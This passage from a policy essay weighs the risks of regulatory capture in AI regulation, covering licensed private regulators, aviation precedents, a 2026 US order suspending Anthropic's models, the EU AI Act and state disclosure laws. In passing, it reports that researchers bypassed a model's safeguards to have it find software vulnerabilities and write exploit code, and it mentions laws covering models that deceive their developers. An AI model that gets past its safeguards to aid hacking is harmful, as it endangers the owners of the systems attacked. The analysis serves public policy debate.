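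The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one for larger competitors and open developers. The November proposals don't look like a simple bid for advantage either. A compulsory wait before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one would delay the leaders first. But a limit on the whole industry's pace might make those leaders harder to overtake.

Sacks's charge implies that Anthropic is insincere, but capture doesn't require insincerity. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday sales of alcohol suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, whose legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied the moral argument for a rule that benefited both groups. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this account to AI in 2023, with sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and executives who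 would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. A company can be both, since Amodei may believe everything he says about the risks and still make money from the rules.

An alliance of this kind can produce a bad rule. Hahn cites a study of a rule that required American power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Environmentalists and eastern coal producers backed it. Eastern coal was high in sulphur, so its producers wanted every plant to have a scrubber, even plants that could have switched to cleaner coal. The rule was very expensive and may have made pollution worse.

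Hahn uses a similar model to explain why new sources of pollution usually face stricter standards than old ones. Industry wants lenient standards and environmentalists want strict ones, so a legislator who has to please both groups must be strict with one kind of source and lenient with the other. Both groups prefer strict standards for new sources, because existing firms save money and environmentalists expect the old plants to close eventually. Keohane and colleagues warn that this can increase pollution, because firms keep their old plants running longer. An AI law that exempted models already on sale would have a similar flaw, although AI models go out of date much faster than power stations.

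But self-interested support does not make a rule bad. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries were the largest producers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Keohane and colleagues, the two companies supported a ban largely because they were best able to develop substitutes. The ban was still needed to protect the ozone layer. Similarly, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, but this doesn't prove him wrong. It makes more sense to look at the rule itself, especially whom it exempts and who writes the tests.

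In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety regulation has most of the features that make capture likely, but he took this as a reason to build in safeguards.

### Threatened professions

Ball worries less that AI companies would capture a regulator than that other interest groups would. He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, whereas AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, bankers and the media, who are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator with broad powers would give them all one place to apply pressure. They might ask it to slow AI development, or to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work.

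This resembles Stigler's account of the 1930s, when railways pressed for tight limits on trucks. It is also plausible that a profession would describe such a rule as a safety measure. But the first half of Ball's argument is out of date, because the leading AI companies are now asking for binding rules. And his example of a rule that requires professional review is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so the professions can evidently press for such rules without a central regulator.

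Ball accepts that interest groups will lobby under any arrangement. He wants legislatures to settle these conflicts openly because the conflicts are political, and he fears that a regulator would present its political choices as technical ones. That is a strong argument against an agency with authority over AI in general. An agency that could only test for biological weapons and similar dangers could do little for a worried lawyer unless it widened its remit, though Wolf would have expected such an agency to seek a wider one.

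### Interviews and news reports

Many AI policy specialists fear the opposite of what Sacks fears. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen cited agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 cited advocacy, and 10 cited the capture of academic research. Nine cited companies' management of information, seven cited the media, and seven cited officials' deference to people of high status.

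These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, so they don't measure how much influence companies exert through it. Seventeen interviews are a reasonable way to list dangers, but they can't establish how often companies have changed a rule or whether the changes were for the worse.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and the evasion of existing law. Companies and officials most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake.

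The definition is broad. It includes breaches and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, but a company that infringes copyright hasn't necessarily captured a regulator. The count also depends on what journalists choose to report. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One of them, Zeerak Talat, told Holyrood in *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens. To show that lobbying had an effect, a researcher would have to compare a rule with what it would have been without the lobbying.

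Even so, some of their examples are persuasive. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. By late November 2026 Brockman was arguing for binding limits on the leading companies. An outsider can't easily tell whether he had changed his mind or had found limits he could accept.

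Capture can therefore produce rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out rivals. An industry powerful enough to sway an agency may also be powerful enough to stop a legislature from creating one, so the risk of capture does not in itself favour having no regulator. Regulators can also be weak simply because they lack money. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties have supported the controls, but Congress has not given the agency enough money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems are out of date.

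### Private regulators under licence

Two proposals try to reduce these failures by bringing competition into regulation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government decide what regulation should achieve and license competing private bodies to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these bodies, but could choose which one and switch between them. The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience. In principle, they could not compete by lowering safety standards, because government would revoke the licence of any that failed to meet its standard.

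Hadfield and Clark want to attract investment into new tools for overseeing AI, which they doubt governments could develop themselves. They also object to letting industry bodies write the standards, because many of the choices are political. Clark is the Anthropic founder whose essay provoked Sacks, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the scheme would at least give outsiders some of the companies' control over safety testing.

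They work through the example of biological weapons. The government would first set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for weaknesses. A group of experts would then license testing companies that could give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and refine the standard as they learned more.

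A government could count self-driving car accidents to see which private regulator had the worst record, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a good testing company has prevented. The experts would therefore have to judge the company's methods, which would require much of the knowledge that the government was supposed to lack. They would probably have to get some of that knowledge from the industry.

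Private regulators might also have too few companies to compete for. Hadfield and Clark argue that government might find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they concede that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market in regulation. As a partial remedy, they suggest a global market in which each country would license the regulators that met its own goals. That would help if enough countries took part.

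The greatest danger is that private regulators will be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei uses that agency as his model for an AI regulator.

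Hadfield and Clark's answer is for government to audit the private regulators and threaten to revoke their licences. How well this works depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that a lenient regulator would gain $20 million a year in extra business and that its licence is worth $200 million. Leniency is profitable unless it brings at least a 10 percent chance each year of losing the licence. If only a disaster would reveal the leniency, and the annual probability of a disaster is 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is $200,000 a year. Government would have to catch lax regulators long before anything went wrong, which takes money, expertise and political will. Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme can't supply the political will.

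### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It also would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Medicare breach.

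Ball wants to protect developers because he sees AI as a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also fears that courts would write the first real standards for AI by accident, as cases came up, and that plaintiffs would pursue whichever company had the most money. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since by Ball's account only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims.

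Several features of the scheme are meant to prevent capture. The commission would license several private bodies but have no general power to make rules, which should limit lobbying and the growth of its remit. Ball also suggests keeping recent industry employees off the boards of these bodies and making staff sell their shares in AI companies. If a private body were negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose legal protection. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

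That threat may be less credible than it looks. If most of the industry used the same lax certifier, a commission might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Companies could then be protected by the number of others using the same certifier. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, which would leave ordinary laxity to routine audits.

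The bargain also has drawbacks for the public. A developer with little fear of lawsuits has no reason to join, and it may be the one that most needs supervision. Developers that do join have less incentive to be careful, because they face less liability. A strict certifier would more than make up for this, but a lax one would leave the public with very little in exchange for the lost lawsuits. Ball offers a variant that would limit this loss by applying the full protection only to harm below a threshold such as $500 million. Above it, a certified company would either lose the protection or have only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Some companies might not join for this weaker protection.

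## Have real interventions failed as the theory predicts?

Both sides of the dispute cite aviation regulators. Critics point to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in Stigler's account kept new airlines out of the market. Amodei wants an AI agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe. The two agencies did different jobs and have very different records.

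### Airlines and aircraft

The board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what price. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and granted none. Its effect on prices is unusually clear because it had no power over flights within a single state. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that the fare from Los Angeles to San Francisco was less than half the fare from Boston to Washington, although the Boston route is only about a fifth longer. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out these controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

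Congress left the FAA's safety rules in place, and flying kept getting safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, but only one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification doesn't explain all of this improvement. Engines became more reliable, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which drive customers away. Every country with a large airline industry also certifies its aircraft, so there is no uncertified industry to serve as a comparison, as California's cheap flights did for the board. Still, the figures show that compulsory safety approval need not stop an industry from growing or improving.

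The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this software. But the FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX later than China and the European Union did.

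The theory predicts roughly this outcome when a regulator depends on a company for information the company has reason to withhold. But having no regulator probably wouldn't have helped. The case is a better argument against letting AI developers test their own models than against requiring tests.

An AI agency that chose which companies could compete, or which customers got a model first, would be doing what the board used to do and could expect similar results. An agency that only tested for dangerous abilities would be more like the FAA, but it would learn more slowly. Airlines make tens of thousands of flights a day, and investigators can usually establish why a plane crashed, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

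### The "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 David Sacks warned that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that regulated industries do well. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and the United States won the Cold War while keeping fairly strict controls on nuclear material.

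Kahn's examples show that industries can survive regulation, but not that regulation costs them little. A restaurant that waits a month for an inspection loses a month's trade, but a frontier model delayed that long may lose much of its lead. Sacks's objection therefore depends on how long models would have to wait. The Trump administration, which Sacks has advised, had by then provided some evidence about this.

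### June 2026

Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills helped persuade Amodei that binding rules were due, also worried the White House. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, President Trump withdrew a draft order on AI hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. He signed another version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing.

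On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. It could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

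Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic then ran the same test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it elsewhere.

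The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the approval for a broad launch to 8 July, a delay of 12 days.

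These delays were shorter than the queues Sacks feared, and they did no obvious lasting damage to Anthropic. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. But senior officials handled only two releases, one at a time, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a queue would be if every developer had to join it.

### Which failures occurred?

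The order of 12 June looks hasty. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the agencies were still developing the test meant to identify dangerous models. This fits Wolf's description of premature remedies, since officials acted before they had decided how to measure the problem.

The order also had side effects of the kind Wolf called derived externalities. It was about foreigners, but Americans lost access as well. Kahn reports that Britain began to assess what it would lose if the United States cut off its access to frontier models. The intelligence company Stratfor warned that such restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell their own models. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

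Feedback has been poor because so much of the policy is secret, and outsiders can't judge whether a policy works if they can't read it. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the government's main AI testing unit to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. The framework was complete by early August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know in October, such as which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign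 governments.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Officials help decide which "trusted partners" get a model early, and early access can be worth a lot in cybersecurity or finance. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models. This spares their developers a burden, but open models are also the ones whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

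Anthropic had particular reason to suspect the government's motives. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The June order may have been retaliation, but a sincere fear of hackers would also explain it. The order gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell which motive was behind it.

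### No settled law

Supporters of regulation accept most of these facts but blame the lack of a proper law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after release, with no agreed threshold, under export laws written for other purposes. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

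Critics of regulation drew the opposite lesson. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that its author had expected the voluntary order to become compulsory in practice, and that it did within weeks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes AI regulation, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. Some technology companies seem to have agreed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described people in the industry as yearning for Biden-style regulation.

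The case for a settled law is stronger on procedure. A statute could have required the government to give notice, state its evidence and face an appeal, and all three were missing on 12 June. It would not have given officials better judgement about the danger of a jailbreak. Passing an AI law also would not automatically stop officials from using export controls, as they did then. Export control is already settled law, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review. To address this problem, Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the earlier one for the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review whatever legal authority the president uses. If those requirements applied only to the new law, an administration in a hurry could avoid them by using a different one.

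Checks before release have a further problem that a better statute might not fix. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that companies' eagerness to launch puts any pre-release check under pressure to finish quickly. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. These would also cover models that are dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them.

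### Europe's timetable

The European Union did pass a detailed law in advance, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It has strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, but the bodies writing them missed their April 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Its stated reason was that the standards and other support for companies were not ready.

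More than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause a few months earlier. The delay was probably partly a sensible response to late standards and partly a concession to lobbying. The legislature had set dates that its own standards process could not meet, which fits Wolf's account of programmes adopted before anyone knows how to carry them out.

The duties for general-purpose models have a better record. They took effect in August 2025 as planned, although the code of practice that explains them came out about two months late. For developers of the most powerful models, the duties include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duties, and legislators added them only after general-purpose systems had become prominent. This history fits both Amodei's concession that an early law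 could miss the real dangers and the reply that legislators can notice the gap and fill it.

Europe's broad rules for many uses of AI were delayed, while its narrower rules for a few developers arrived on time. One law can't establish a pattern, but a plausible reason for the difference is that risk assessments and incident reports are similar whatever people use a model for, whereas a standard for fair hiring is little help with medical devices.

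### Disclosure and incident reports

Three American states have chosen even narrower duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois passed a third in July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices.

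*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the R Street Institute, also a critic of regulation, put New York's law on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

These duties do demand less of a regulator than licensing does. To license a model, an agency has to decide how much danger is acceptable and whether the model exceeds it. California's officials mainly have to check whether a company has published a safety plan, followed it and reported what went wrong, while the company supplies the technical knowledge.

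The drawback is that the company also sets much of the standard it is held to. A developer that promises to run a specific test can get into legal trouble for skipping it, so a vaguer plan is safer. Public criticism may discourage vague plans. An independent auditor can expose a company that doesn't follow its plan, but can't strengthen a weak plan if the audit checks only whether the company followed it.

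*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The disclosure it requires gives later lawmakers evidence to work from. This is a good answer to Wolf's worry about premature programmes if companies disclose the right things.

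OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal suggests that developers may not have to report some serious incidents under California's SB 53. The law had been in force for more than five months when the breach happened, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that the threshold for catastrophe is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A breach that hurt nobody seems to fall outside the definition. Ziosi accepts that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

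In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. After the crash, the government set up a confidential reporting system for near misses, which NASA runs and the FAA funds. Pilots who report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI would work only if engineers reported harmless failures and did not expect to be punished for it.

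### How long would proof take?

No evidence yet shows that the state laws have made AI safer. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, Illinois's law is younger, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. OpenAI's two training pauses came while SB 53 was in force, but the incidents that led to them would have put pressure on the company even without the law.

More time will help less than one might hope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a rule would halve it. The table gives the chance of no catastrophe.

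| Period | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10 years | 90% | 95% |
| 20 years | 82% | 90% |
| 50 years | 61% | 78% |

Halving the risk of a catastrophe would be an enormous achievement, but even if the rule did that, twenty years with no catastrophe would be almost as likely without the rule as with it. Such a record would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the rule worked. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but a reporting law should increase the number of known incidents even if fewer happen.

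Comparing states won't solve the problem either. The Senate could judge the Civil Aeronautics Board by comparing flights it regulated with flights it didn't, but frontier developers sell the same models across the country. If California's law makes a company more careful, people in Texas benefit too.

The harm an intervention does, such as Anthropic's customers losing access to Fable for 19 days, is much easier to observe than any disasters it prevents. A record this short will therefore tend to make regulation look worse than it is. But the faults of the 12 June order are clear even without an estimate of its benefits.
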